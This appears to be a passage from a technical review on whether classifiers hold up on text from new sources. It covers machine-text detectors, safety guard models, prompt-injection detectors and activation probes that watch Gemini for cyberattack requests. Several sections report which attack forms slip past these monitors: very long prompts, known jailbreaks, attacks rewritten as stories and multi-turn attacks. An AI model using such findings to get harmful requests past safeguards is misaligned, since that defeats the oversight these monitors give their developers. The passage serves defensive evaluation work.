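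The last two columns show that on SemEval, at a threshold of 0.999, the baseline still caught 92% of the machine-written texts but also flagged 38% of the human ones. The new machine-written texts scored about as high as the old ones, but so did many of the new human texts. Recall at a fixed false positive rate can therefore fall sharply because of the human texts, even though recall at a fixed threshold depends only on the machine-written ones.

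Macko and colleagues trained the other five detectors on more varied data, including extra human texts and machine-written texts altered to evade detection. One was built on the same underlying model as the baseline. At 5% false positives, its recall was 68% on SemEval but only 5% on MIX. On familiar social media posts its recall was 78%, lower than the baseline's. The best of the five, built on a larger model, reached 83% on SemEval and 52% on MIX. MIX was not fully independent for these five detectors, because Macko and colleagues had used 2,000 of its texts to choose among training checkpoints. Choosing a detector by recall on the original datasets would have meant picking the baseline.

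In *WAVEDETECT* (2026), Liu, Qin and colleagues describe a detector that measures how predictable each word in a text is and looks for rhythms in the resulting sequence. They trained it on about 6 million texts from RAID, a collection that covers 11 generators and eight subject areas and includes texts altered to evade detection. They set aside every text from 100 of the prompts for testing. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, WaveDetect caught 54.7% of the machine-written texts. Binoculars, which needs no training, caught 35.8%, and RADAR, a ready-made detector, caught 0.9%. The paper mentions no separate data for setting the score thresholds that give this false positive rate, so they probably come from the test texts.

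The comparison favours WaveDetect because the test texts came from generators it had seen in training, although the prompts were new. A second version, trained without the altered texts or the varied sampling settings, caught only 7.8%. Liu and colleagues also tested both versions on other collections, but report only AUC for those.

| Test | WaveDetect, all training data | WaveDetect, less training data | Binoculars |
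|---|---|---|---|
| RAID, same generators | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Versions of GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Versions of GPT-4 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Versions of Claude Sonnet | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Medical and legal text | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.92 |

The version trained on more data did far better on RAID but worse on all four families of newer models. In these figures, new generators seem to hurt detection much more than new subject areas do, but they may not be the main cause, because the prompts and the human texts also changed between the collections. Even on GPT-4 text, which both collections contain, the same detector's AUC was 0.99 on RAID and 0.80 on the newer collection. Updates to GPT-4 may explain some of that drop.

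### Changing one part at a time

In contrast, La Cava and Tagarelli (2025) concluded in *OpenTuringBench* that detectors have more trouble with an unseen subject area than with an unseen generator. Their collection has 543,091 texts. They trained detectors on 264,321 news articles, some written by journalists and the rest by seven open models prompted with the journalists' headlines. They then varied the generator, the subject and the way of producing the text in separate tests.

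The paper's main evidence for its conclusion comes from a harder task, naming the author of each text. The essay test had seven possible authors and the unseen-generator test had two, so the scores aren't comparable. The results for telling human from machine text are a fairer guide, and they mostly support the same conclusion. Ten of 12 detectors had higher recall on news from the unseen model than on essays. The table shows one of them, LM Detector, a small fine-tuned language model.

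| Test | Recall of LM Detector |
|---|---|
| News, same models and settings | 99.9% |
| News, unseen model | 99.9% |
| News, same models with more random sampling | 98.0% |
| Essays, same models | 97.6% |
| Journalists' articles revised by the models | 12.7% |
| Continuations of journalists' articles by the models | 1.1% |

The difference between an unseen generator and an unseen subject is tiny here compared with the loss on texts that people and models wrote together. La Cava and Tagarelli's own detector followed the same pattern. Its published recall was 0.239 on revised articles and 0.156 on continuations, but these figures appear to average over human and machine texts. If so, it caught only about 13% and 3% of the machine texts, respectively. The "machine" label is less clear-cut for revised articles because a person wrote the original.

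The finding about unseen generators rests on one model, Yi-1.5-9B, and 8,193 texts. Yi has the same architecture as Llama, one of the training models, so it may have been an easy case. People wrote none of the 6,573 essays, so the detectors' false-alarm rate on essays is unknown.

The detectors also kept the decision rules they had learned from the training news, with no fixed false positive rate, so high recall can be worthless. A detector based on entropy, which measures how unpredictable each next word is, caught 99.9% of the unseen model's texts, but its precision of 0.516 implies that it also flagged over 90% of the human-written ones. LM Detector had a precision of 0.999 on the same test, so its recall there is more convincing.

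Sampling settings strongly affected some detectors. One detector that relies on the text's probability under a language model caught 98.9% of the original machine-written news, but 34.2% when the same models generated text with more random sampling. Text generated by one model at two sampling settings can therefore be, in effect, two different sources for one detector and nearly the same source for another.

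Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, varied the instructions as well as the generator. The 1,882 Russian documents include 1,079 by four recent models and 803 written by people before 2022. Each model wrote on 45 tasks under three kinds of instruction: a neutral brief, a strict editorial brief, and a brief to avoid typical features of machine writing. The detector was simple and used 22 style features. Kirichenko left out one group of texts at a time and measured recall at a 1% false positive rate on the test documents. The table also gives results at a fixed threshold of 0.5, where recall is calculated from the published false positive rate and balanced accuracy (the average of recall and specificity).

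| Group left out of training | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 0.5 | False positive rate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.2% | 97.8% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92.2% | 96.7% | 3.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 88.5% | 95.2% | 3.6% |
| Neutral brief | 98.6% | 99.7% | 3.3% |
| Strict editorial brief | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| Brief to avoid machine-like features | 65.2% | 88.6% | 4.1% |
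| Analytical articles | 98.6% | 98.9% | 2.6% |
| Commercial articles | 97.5% | 98.3% | 5.6% |
| Search-engine articles | 3.1% | 98.6% | 31.0% |

Every row but the last uses the same 392 human texts for testing, so those rows are easy to compare. Leaving out a generator reduced recall somewhat, but leaving out the brief to avoid machine-like features reduced it much more. For that brief, the false positive rate at a threshold of 0.5 hardly changed while recall fell to 88.6%, so the machine-written texts were harder to recognise.

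The 3.1% figure for search-engine articles (web pages written to rank highly in search results) has a different cause, probably the narrow range of human writing in the training data more than the new subject. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector still caught 98.6% of these articles, but it also flagged 31% of the human texts. Kirichenko always kept human news, science and translations out of training. Leaving out search-engine articles as well left only 180 human texts for training, all of them free-form prose. The detector then wrongly flagged 52% of the scientific texts, a kind of writing also tested in the other rows.

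That figure is also unstable. Correcting a fault in the validation splits led to a different regularization strength for the detector, and this change alone lowered recall on search-engine articles by 87 points, while AUC fell by only 0.05. The setting chosen with the faulty splits happened to work better on the new genre, which nobody could have known from the validation data.

The study has other limits. No platform supplied both human and machine-written texts, so the detector could partly rely on traces of a text's source. With only 392 human texts, a 1% false positive rate also allows only three or four false alarms.

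### Which part of the source matters

The two studies that changed the generator while keeping most other things the same found small or moderate losses. Changes in how a model produced the text could cause much larger losses. Kirichenko cites an earlier Russian collection, CoAT, in which a detector's accuracy was 0.99 on freely generated text, 0.768 on paraphrases and 0.621 on machine translations, although the generators also differed between these tasks.

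*Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (Kristanto, Hakim and Yusuf, 2025) reports a similar pattern for a detector trained on GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 text from a collection of 30,000 documents. The detector's accuracy was 90.1% on GPT-3.5, 87.5% on GPT-4 and 86.8% on Claude 3 Opus, but 73.1% on text paraphrased by another program. This evidence is weaker because the recall reported for the whole test set is higher than these figures for its parts allow.

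Loosening a detector's threshold may not raise recall much when the text has changed. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), which tests detectors on Chinese text that models wrote, rewrote or filled in, notes that accepting more false positives "cannot restore signals that collaboration has removed".

New subject areas had less consistent effects. LM Detector lost little recall on essays, and Kirichenko's detector lost little on analytical or commercial articles. The largest failures at a fixed false positive rate occurred when the human writing was unfamiliar or when the human writing used for training had too little variety. A test that replaces only the machine-written texts would not reveal these failures.

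If the same holds for fraud requests, the company would learn little by giving its old prompts to a second language model. It would learn more by changing the instructions, having people edit some of the generated messages, and adding harmless messages from a new group of users.

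## Safety classifiers on new prompts

Whether a request is harmful depends on a policy, unlike who wrote a text, which is a matter of fact. So when a safety classifier's recall falls on new prompts, the classifier may be missing requests it was built to catch, or the new prompts may have been labelled under a different policy.

### How developers build a safety classifier

Developers often begin with a written policy. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe one used at Anthropic, called a constitution, which lists what the classifier should block and allow. The chemical weapons version says to block help with acquiring restricted chemicals and to allow explanations of high-school chemistry. A language model that does not refuse harmful requests wrote queries in every category, along with answers to them. Sharma and colleagues then translated and paraphrased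 the examples to add variety, and had a model generate attempts to get past the safeguards. Finally, they fine-tuned language models on all of this, together with a pool of harmless text to limit false alarms.

Test prompts set aside from such data come from the same source as the training prompts. Sharma and colleagues tested their guarded system on 5,681 attack prompts that used techniques absent from the rewriting steps, and it refused over 95% of them. But they built this test set themselves, and they chose the classifiers' thresholds to maximise recall on their own collection of attacks, subject to limits on false alarms.

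Other developers mix existing datasets with generated text. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, built a small guard model for Russian and English this way, then checked how much of each test set also appeared in their training data. On a set of Russian prompt injections they had assembled, their guard missed 4 of 4,417, while the 14 other guards they compared caught between 53% and 93%. At least 27.1% of the set overlapped with the training data, but recall on the remaining 3,220 or so prompts was above 0.998 even if all 4 misses were among them. The overlap they found therefore can't explain the guard's lead. Its training data may have contained similar prompts that the check missed, or more prompts of the same kind.

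Oblakov and colleagues also held out a set of 156 requests and 156 responses and used it only once, after finalizing the model. This keeps model selection from inflating the score, but the score can still be higher than it would be on text from other sources, because the same team wrote the set. Tests that a team builds itself can also affect rankings. Their guard ranked third out of 35 across all 19 benchmark groups, but fifth without the three groups they had built and used during development.

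### Ten guard models on 145 new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) compared ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but was only 33.8% accurate on the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B fell by only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%, and Young concluded that it generalised best.

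Accuracy is misleading here because the two sets contain different shares of harmful prompts. By Young's totals, 800 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmful, compared with 135 of the 145 new ones. A guard that classifies harmless prompts more reliably than harmful ones would lose accuracy on the new set even if its recall stayed the same.

The published figures are enough to estimate recall to within a few percentage points. The new set has 135 harmful prompts and 10 harmless ones, and Qwen3Guard-8B classified 49 of the 145 correctly. It therefore caught between 39 and 49 of the harmful prompts, a recall of 29% to 36%. The 95% confidence intervals for those two values together run from 22% to 45%. Recall is more likely to be near 29% than 36%, because the guard correctly passed 91% of harmless prompts overall and so probably passed about nine of these ten. The same calculation works for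 other guards.

| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Qwen3Guard-8B lost most of its recall on the new prompts, a drop of between 53 and 62 points. Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy fell by 26 points, but it caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. Most of its accuracy on the public set came from letting harmless prompts through.

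Granite Guardian 3.2 5B caught about half of the harmful prompts in both sets. A guard with a recall of 50% that correctly passed 66% of harmless prompts would have an accuracy of 56% on the public set and 51% on the new one, so the change in the mix of harmful and harmless prompts explains about 5 points of the 6.5-point drop in accuracy. The small gap doesn't show that the guard is good, since flagging prompts by coin toss would produce no gap in recall. The format of Granite Guardian's answers may have been part of the problem. It explicitly allowed only 12.5% of harmful prompts, which suggests that many of its misses were replies in which Young's software could not find a verdict.

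### Why recall fell on the new prompts

Qwen3Guard-8B may have seen some of the public prompts in training. It may also have struggled with the new prompts because they came from an unfamiliar source, or because they were harder to classify, whoever wrote them. Young suspects that training data contamination played a part, but acknowledges that the study can't prove it.

Oblakov and colleagues tested the same model on unpublished Russian prompts that their team had written. It missed only 8% of the harmful requests in their original wording, with a false positive rate of 3%. If its high recall on public prompts had come mainly from training on them, it should have done badly on these as well. The result also shows that a guard's recall does not always fall much on prompts from a new source, even in a different language.

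Their check for overlap supports the same conclusion. On one public test set, their own guard's recall fell only from 0.806 to 0.784 after they removed the category of prompts that overlapped with its training data. The effect could still be larger for Qwen3Guard-8B, which is a different guard.

The content of Young's prompts probably matters more. The public prompts mostly state a harmful aim openly, while some of the new ones are mild or ambiguous. One asks which household chemicals should never be mixed, which is ordinary safety advice. In another, a customer whose grandmother has died asks for a refund after the deadline. The sizes of Young's categories imply that Young counted refusal as the correct answer to both. A guard that allows them may be applying its own policy correctly. Annotators agreed closely on the labels for the new prompts, which shows that they understood the categories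 in the same way, but not that Alibaba would label the prompts as they did.

Disputed labels can't account for the whole drop. If 30 of the 135 prompts should have counted as harmless and Qwen3Guard-8B let all 30 through, its recall on the other 105 would still be only 37% to 47%. I think harder prompts explain most of the remaining drop, because the same guard did so well on the Russian requests, though those may have been unusually easy. A better test would be to write new prompts to the specifications of the public collections, as Miller and colleagues did for reading comprehension. If recall fell on those too, contamination or overtuning would be a more likely cause.

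### A detector tested on a different task

*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme result for ProtectAI v2, a widely used detector of prompt injections. The detector had an F1 of 1.000 on 50 records written by a language model, which the paper says overlap with publicly known attacks. Its F1 was 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. Neves and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of memorisation and a complete failure to generalise.

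But the two sets test for different things. The harmful half of the JailbreakBench set consists of plain requests, such as one for a defamatory article about a US president, without the inserted instructions that make a prompt injection. ProtectAI v2 flagged none of the harmful requests and about 1% of the harmless ones. If the label were "contains a prompt injection", all 200 prompts would be negatives, and the detector would have classified 199 of them correctly.

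The F1 of zero also can't be the best F1 at any threshold, although the paper's table describes it that way. Flagging all 200 prompts would give a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. The score must come from a fixed threshold. The detector's AUC on this set was 0.600, so harmful requests did tend to score slightly higher than harmless ones.

Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose language model that Neves and colleagues prompted to look for prompt injections and jailbreaks, caught 91% of the requests with a false positive rate of 8%, so they were not especially hard to recognise. A company that relied only on ProtectAI v2 to block harmful requests would therefore have a serious problem, but it would have chosen the wrong kind of tool. ProtectAI v2's result on these requests is weak evidence of how well it recognises new prompt injections.

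Neves and colleagues' own detector, GuardNet, is a better example of a loss on new prompts, though it faced the same change of task. Its F1 fell from 0.92 on the 50 records to 0.714 on JailbreakBench, and its AUC fell from 0.947 to 0.747. The 0.92 is inflated because they compared many versions on those 50 records and reported the best score over all thresholds. With an ordinary threshold of 0.5, the final version scored about 0.77. The 0.714 is also the best score at any threshold on the new set, and it is only slightly above the 0.667 that comes from flagging everything. At that best threshold, GuardNet caught 85% of the harmful requests but also flagged 53% of the harmless ones.

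### Probes trained on synthetic conversations

Developers also use language models to write training data for probes. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as those about medical treatment or investments. GPT-4o wrote the training data, which consists of about 8,000 examples in four languages that vary in tone and length.

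When the researchers asked GPT-4o directly for examples, it relied too much on particular words to signal the stakes. They therefore had it invent pairs of situations first and then write messages for each, and they removed examples dominated by such words. Some cues were still hard to avoid, and a classifier that used only word counts correctly labelled 88.9% of the training data. "Crisis" and "emergency" suggested high stakes, while "minor" and "whiskers" suggested low stakes. The finished probe still wrongly flagged a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, and stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted the word "emergency".

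The probes' AUC was above 0.99 on synthetic test data but averaged about 0.916 on six other datasets, which included medical records, conversations between doctors and patients, and social media posts. This drop is close to the one Fomin found when leaving out whole datasets. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model tested.

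As with the fraud classifier, recall at a strict threshold falls by more than the drop in AUC suggests. If positive and negative scores were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUC of 0.99 would correspond to 83% recall at a 1% false positive rate, and an AUC of 0.916 to 35%, which is close to the measured 43%.

Recall on real traffic could be lower still. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o rate every example from 1 to 10 and dropped those it rated from 4 to 7, so the test sets contain few borderline cases. GPT-4o also labelled both the training and test data, but its labels seem reasonable. On a small sample, human reviewers agreed with them 87% of the time and with one another 78% of the time.

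McKenzie and colleagues then further trained their synthetic-data probes on a few examples from four of the six datasets. As few as 32 examples, half of them high-stakes, improved the average AUC on those datasets, and with more examples the probes outperformed the best prompted language model. Even with 256 of the new examples, probes first trained on synthetic data did better than probes trained on the new examples alone.

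After this extra training, the test examples no longer came from a new source, so the improvement may not carry over to other sources. That is fine for a company that wants to monitor its own traffic, provided it tests on different messages from those it trains on. Finding the examples may be the hard part, because at the earlier rate of 3 fraud requests per 1,000 messages, reviewers would have to read about 5,300 messages to find 16.

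### How varied the synthetic data must be

Some probes need much more synthetic data than others. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (October 2026), Checkervarty attributes most of the difference to how well training on one kind of conversation prepares a probe for other kinds. The study covered three tasks: recognising high-stakes situations, replies that could harm someone, and whether a reply follows the user's instructions. Four language models wrote the training data, and Checkervarty tested the probes on 14 collections of conversations, treating each collection as one kind.

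Checkervarty estimated how many training examples a probe needs to make half of its eventual improvement. When the training examples were all of the same kind as the test examples, the estimate was about 7 to 11 for all three tasks. Across all the learning curves, which mostly used mixed training data, the median was 22 for both high-stakes situations and harmful replies, but 164 for following instructions.

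A probe trained on one way of failing to follow instructions, such as refusing without good reason, learns little about another, such as contradicting a document the user supplied. Checkervarty measured this by training probes on one kind of conversation and testing them on the others, using either generated or real examples for both steps.

| Task | AUC on other kinds, generated examples | AUC on other kinds, real examples |
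|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful replies | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Following instructions | 0.80 | 0.59 |

The tasks rank in the same order in both columns, but every score is lower on real examples. Generated conversations of different kinds seem to have more in common with one another than real ones do. A company might train a probe on generated phishing requests, find that it also detects generated requests for fake invoices, and wrongly conclude that it would detect real requests for fake invoices.

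This also affects Checkervarty's rule for deciding how much data to generate. With K kinds of conversation and an AUC of T on other kinds, the rule estimates that a mixed training set must be

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

times as large as a set containing only the right kind. For following instructions, K is 6. The generated examples give T = 0.80 and R = 3.0, while the real ones give T = 0.59 and R = 5.1. The measured value was about 5 on generated examples and 4.7 on real ones, so a developer who had only generated examples would have produced too few. Checkervarty presents the rule as a rough guide. It came within a factor of two of the measured value for 12 of 14 collections with real examples and 8 of 13 with generated ones.

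Generating more examples did not close the gap between probes trained on generated text and those trained on real text. Probes trained on real examples of the right kind reached an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00, while those trained on generated examples of the same kind levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96. On the hardest task, following instructions, it helped more to describe the test's kinds of conversation in the generation prompt, which raised the AUC by 0.14 to 0.18 for three of the four generators. The AUC also depended on the generator. With that detailed prompt and 590 examples, it was 0.93 with text from DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 0.71 with text from Nemotron-3-Ultra.

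These results may be slightly better than a developer with no real data would get, because Checkervarty used real examples from the same collections as the tests to decide when to stop training each probe.

### A small gap

Not every study finds a large loss. Dewangan and Msahli (2026), in *An Inline Guardrail Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems*, built a guard for language models that process messages between vehicles and roadside equipment. They simulated its training and test data, using scripts to turn ordinary messages into attacks. The guard's AUC was 0.94 on this test data, 0.91 on a subset of a network intrusion dataset, and 0.89 on a set of altered traffic messages. They report that it missed about 2.0% to 4.2% of attacks across the three sets, with false positive rates of about 2.7% to 3.4%.

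If these figures are right, recall fell by only about 2 points. One possible reason is that traffic messages are much more uniform than requests to a chatbot. The altered messages may also resemble the training attacks, since both are modified versions of existing messages.

However, the reported AUCs are too low for the reported error rates. Every attack that a classifier flags scores above every harmless message that it doesn't flag, so its AUC must be at least its recall multiplied by one minus its false positive rate. With a recall of 0.98 and a false positive rate of 0.027, the AUC should be at least 0.954, but the paper reports 0.94. Even the worst error rates it gives for any of the three sets imply an AUC of at least 0.925, higher than the 0.91 and 0.89 it reports for the outside datasets. The AUC and the error rates may describe different parts of the system. Until that is clear,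 the study is weak evidence that recall stayed high.

### What refusals on live traffic measure

Developers can measure a classifier's effect on refusals in real traffic more easily than its recall. Sharma and colleagues ran their improved classifiers on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. The classifiers raised the share of refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. This increase is a useful measure of false alarms because very few people ask a chatbot for help with chemical weapons. For the same reason, it is almost useless for measuring recall. If 5 of the 5,000 conversations had been dangerous, catching all of them rather than none would have changed the refusal rate by only 0.1 points.

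The strongest evidence that the method stops determined attackers comes from an earlier version of the system. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get past it, and none found a single technique that worked on all ten target questions. However, that version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The later version has a low false-alarm rate, but those participants never attacked it.

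## Splitting data so that tuning and testing are independent

If the fraud company splits its messages at random, the test set will share prompts, writing style and some nearly identical messages with the tuning data. To learn how well the classifier does on new text, the company has to split its data by origin before it trains anything.

### The steps in order

Suppose the company has messages from four sources: two language models, a public dataset and a group of paid writers. Each source includes both fraud requests and harmless messages. The company could proceed as follows:

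1. List every source. For each text, record the generator or author, the prompt or template, the date, and who or what assigned the label.
2. Remove near-duplicates, both within sources and between them.
3. Group texts that share a template, an author or a seed prompt (an example that a model was asked to vary). Assign each group as a whole to training, validation or testing.
4. Set aside two whole sources, such as the second language model and the paid writers. Use only the other two to train classifiers, choose one and set its threshold.
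5. Freeze the classifier and the threshold.
6. Test once, on unused groups from the tuning sources and on the two sources set aside.
7. Report recall and the false positive rate for each source separately.

Removing near-duplicates, keeping groups together and freezing the classifier all address selection optimism, V − S. Near-duplicates inflate a score through memory rather than selection, but they also push V above S. Listing the sources, setting some aside and reporting each one separately address the source gap, S − T. These steps can help the company see the gap, but they don't shrink it. In the fraud example, recall would be about 0.95 on new messages from the first language model and closer to 0.74 on the paid writers' messages, if those writers write as real users do.

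*CHiPS* (2026), a study of authorship identification in Romanian texts, kept all fragments of one work in the same split, made every choice on training and validation data, and used the test set once. Scoring rules should also be settled before the test. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), which tests whether AI tutors give in to mistaken students, has 60 families of related questions per subject. The researchers refined their scoring rules on 18 of these families and kept the other 42 for the main results.

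### Near-duplicates and shared templates

A random split can put copies of much of the test set into the training set. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) examined two collections of purchase records in which the same item descriptions recur. About 61% of the test descriptions in each collection also appeared in training after a random split, but none did when the split kept identical descriptions together.

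Exact copies are easy to find. To find looser matches, developers usually turn each text into a list of numbers and measure how similar the lists are. *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* (2026) used this method to filter out close matches between generated training documents and real validation and test documents. After filtering, the average similarity was 0.27, on a scale where 1 means the same mix of words, but the closest pair still scored 0.91. A filter based on words can also miss two messages that follow the same template in different words, so the company needs to record templates and group messages by them.

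How much grouping matters depends on the data. *The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (2026) tested programs that identify which application produced a stretch of encrypted network traffic. On one dataset, an existing program's macro-F1 fell from 0.996 with a random split to 0.640 when all traffic from a recording session stayed in one split. On another dataset, it was 0.768 with the random split and 0.772 with the grouped one. A classifier given only the session's identifier scored 0.983 on the first dataset's random split, which explains the drop there. The fraud company could run the same check by training a classifier on template numbers alone.

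Grouping texts by everything they have in common may put nearly all of them in one group, which can't be divided between tuning and testing. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026) used 1,833 pairs of old and new features to evaluate a program that translates database code. Originally, 72% of the test items had a correct answer that also appeared in another split. Grouping by both answer and documentation family would have put 96% of the pairs in one group, so the researchers grouped by answer alone. As a result, most of the test set's documentation families still appeared in training.

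A developer in this position can group the data by whatever will be new when the classifier is in use. Anglin recommends splitting by author if the classifier will process text from new authors, but considers this unnecessary if it will process text only from authors already in the collection. The fraud company's classifier will mostly process text from new users, so the company should split by author.

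### The Gemini probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes an unusually careful split. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, built probes that read the activations of the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes Google now uses on Gemini.

They trained most of the probes on short attacks, conversations that gradually turn malicious, and harmless text. According to their main description, they chose among the trained probes and set thresholds using only short attacks and short harmless prompts. The test set added very long prompts, known jailbreaks, and attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. Harmless traffic came from one Google product for training and from another for validation and testing. The validation traffic included no coding prompts, while the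 test traffic included only coding prompts.

Validation and testing used different kinds of text so that thresholds would not be tuned on the test distribution. The test results therefore include any drop in performance from a threshold that no longer suits the text. Studies of machine-written text often leave out this drop by setting a new threshold for each test set. The separation may not have been complete, since an appendix also lists validation examples for long prompts and jailbreaks.

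To set a threshold, Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted average of error rates. A missed attack has a weight of 5, a false alarm on ordinary harmless text has a weight of 50, and a false alarm on harmless text about cybersecurity has a weight of 2. With only short attacks and ordinary text in validation, the quantity to minimise is

(50 × false positive rate + 5 × miss rate)/55,

where the miss rate is one minus recall. One percentage point of false alarms therefore costs as much as ten points of recall. Lowering the threshold to catch 3 more attacks in every 100 is worthwhile only if it flags fewer than 3 more harmless prompts in every 1,000.

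The table gives recall for two probes at thresholds chosen this way. The linear mean probe scores every token (a word or part of a word) and averages the scores. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study averages the scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

| Test source | Linear mean probe | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|
| Short attacks | 86.3% | 91.4% |
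| Attacks over several turns | 36.7% | 73.8% |
| Attacks in very long prompts | 0.9% | 97.0% |
| Known jailbreaks | 29.5% | 97.6% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 52.4% | 57.5% |

The linear mean probe missed 13.69% of short attacks but 99.13% of long ones, because it averages scores over all the tokens in a prompt. A 1,000-token request in a 900,000-token prompt makes up about 0.1% of the tokens, so even very high scores on the request hardly change the average. A validation set of short prompts could not have revealed this problem.

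Long harmless prompts were just as necessary for the test. One design that used the highest single-token scores caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

Kramár and colleagues built the long attacks by inserting short requests into large amounts of code. Of 2,147 such prompts, 1,711 (about four-fifths) contained a request that was also in the probes' short training data, so the team removed those prompts. The published miss rates suggest that the final test used only about 231 long attacks.

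### Choosing among 100 seeds

Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design with 100 random seeds, which set the starting values for training, and kept the seed with the lowest validation loss (the weighted error above). They compared its test loss with that of the seed with the median validation loss. Choosing the seed this way lowered test loss by a mean of 0.008 and a median of 0.003 across the ten designs, though it slightly raised test loss for one of them.

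Often a much better seed was available than the one chosen by validation. For one design, test loss was 0.076 with the typical seed, 0.045 with the chosen one and 0.022 with the best of the 100. Averaged over the ten designs, choosing by validation gave about a third of the possible improvement. This figure somewhat understates how well validation worked, because the lowest of 100 test losses is partly luck. But a validation set without long prompts or jailbreaks can't show which seeds handle them well. Kramár and colleagues suggest that a better mix of validation data might bring the chosen seed closer to the best one.

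Once a source is used for validation, it can no longer serve as an independent test. A developer with only one new source therefore has to choose whether to use it for tuning or testing. A developer with several can tune on some and test on the others.

### How much related texts are worth

Keeping all messages from a template in the same split prevents leakage between splits, but the messages within a split are still related. If a classifier misses one message from a template, it will probably miss others from that template. A thousand related messages therefore provide less information about recall than a thousand unrelated ones.

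Count each positive as 1 if the classifier catches it and 0 if not. With true recall r and n independent positives, the variance of measured recall is r(1 − r)/n. Now suppose the positives come in groups of m per template, and that results within a template have correlation c. Each positive then tends to vary together with m − 1 others, and the variance becomes

r(1 − r)/n × (1 + (m − 1)c).

This is the variance that an independent sample of

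n/(1 + (m − 1)c)

positives would have, a number called the effective sample size. If c is 0, it equals the number of texts. If c is 1, every message from a template gives the same result, and it equals the number of templates.

Suppose the company tests its classifier on 1,000 positives from 50 templates, with c = 0.3. Each template has 20 messages, so the effective sample size is 1,000/(1 + 19 × 0.3), or about 149. At a recall of 0.95, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points, compared with 0.7 if the messages were independent. Selection optimism grows in proportion to the standard error.

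| Templates | Messages per template | Total positives | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 149 |
| 50 | 40 | 2,000 | 157 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 270 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Doubling the number of messages from the same 50 templates barely raises the effective size, which can't exceed 50/0.3, or about 167, however many messages are added. Writing 50 more templates raises it far more, even if the total number of messages stays the same.

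A correlation of 0.3 is realistic. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when chatbots name individual people in their answers, collected about 20 responses per prompt and measured a correlation of 0.258 between responses to the same prompt. As a result, its 2,400 responses gave only as much information as about 407 independent ones. For recall, the correlation c is the variance of true recall between templates divided by r(1 − r), where r is the average recall. If r is 0.95 and c is 0.3, true recall has a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points across templates.

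Estimates of c need checking, because a wrong one can change the effective sample size several-fold. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests language models on about 5,200 questions about machine faults, all derived from 118 rules. The paper estimates the correlation within rules at about 0.90 and the effective number of questions at about 130. That number is probably too low, because the paper also reports that a model's accuracy typically varied between rules with a standard deviation of 0.22. At an accuracy of 0.75, this implies a correlation of about 0.25 and an effective size of more than 400. The general warning still holds, since even 400 is less than a tenth of 5,200.

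Ignoring the grouping makes confidence intervals too narrow. In simulations by Anglin, 5 to 50 people each wrote about 30 texts, true recall was 0.90 and the correlation was about 0.11. The 95% confidence intervals calculated as if the texts were independent contained the true recall only about 65% of the time. Using the effective sample size and correcting for the small number of people brought this close to 95%. For the company's 1,000 positives at a measured recall of 0.95, this method gives an interval of about 0.90 to 0.98, instead of 0.93 to 0.96.

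### The limits of held-out sources

Leave-one-source-out testing makes good use of scarce data. But like nested cross-validation, it measures a procedure rather than one finished classifier, and its results depend on which sources the developer has.

Holding out one source understates the drop in accuracy on new text if a source built the same way stays in training. In Fomin's study, accuracy on harmful requests fell much further when training excluded both AdvBench and HarmBench than when it excluded only one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared those two collections with 9,089 real chatbot queries. On two measures, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Those queries were ordinary, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the benchmarks differ from real attacks.

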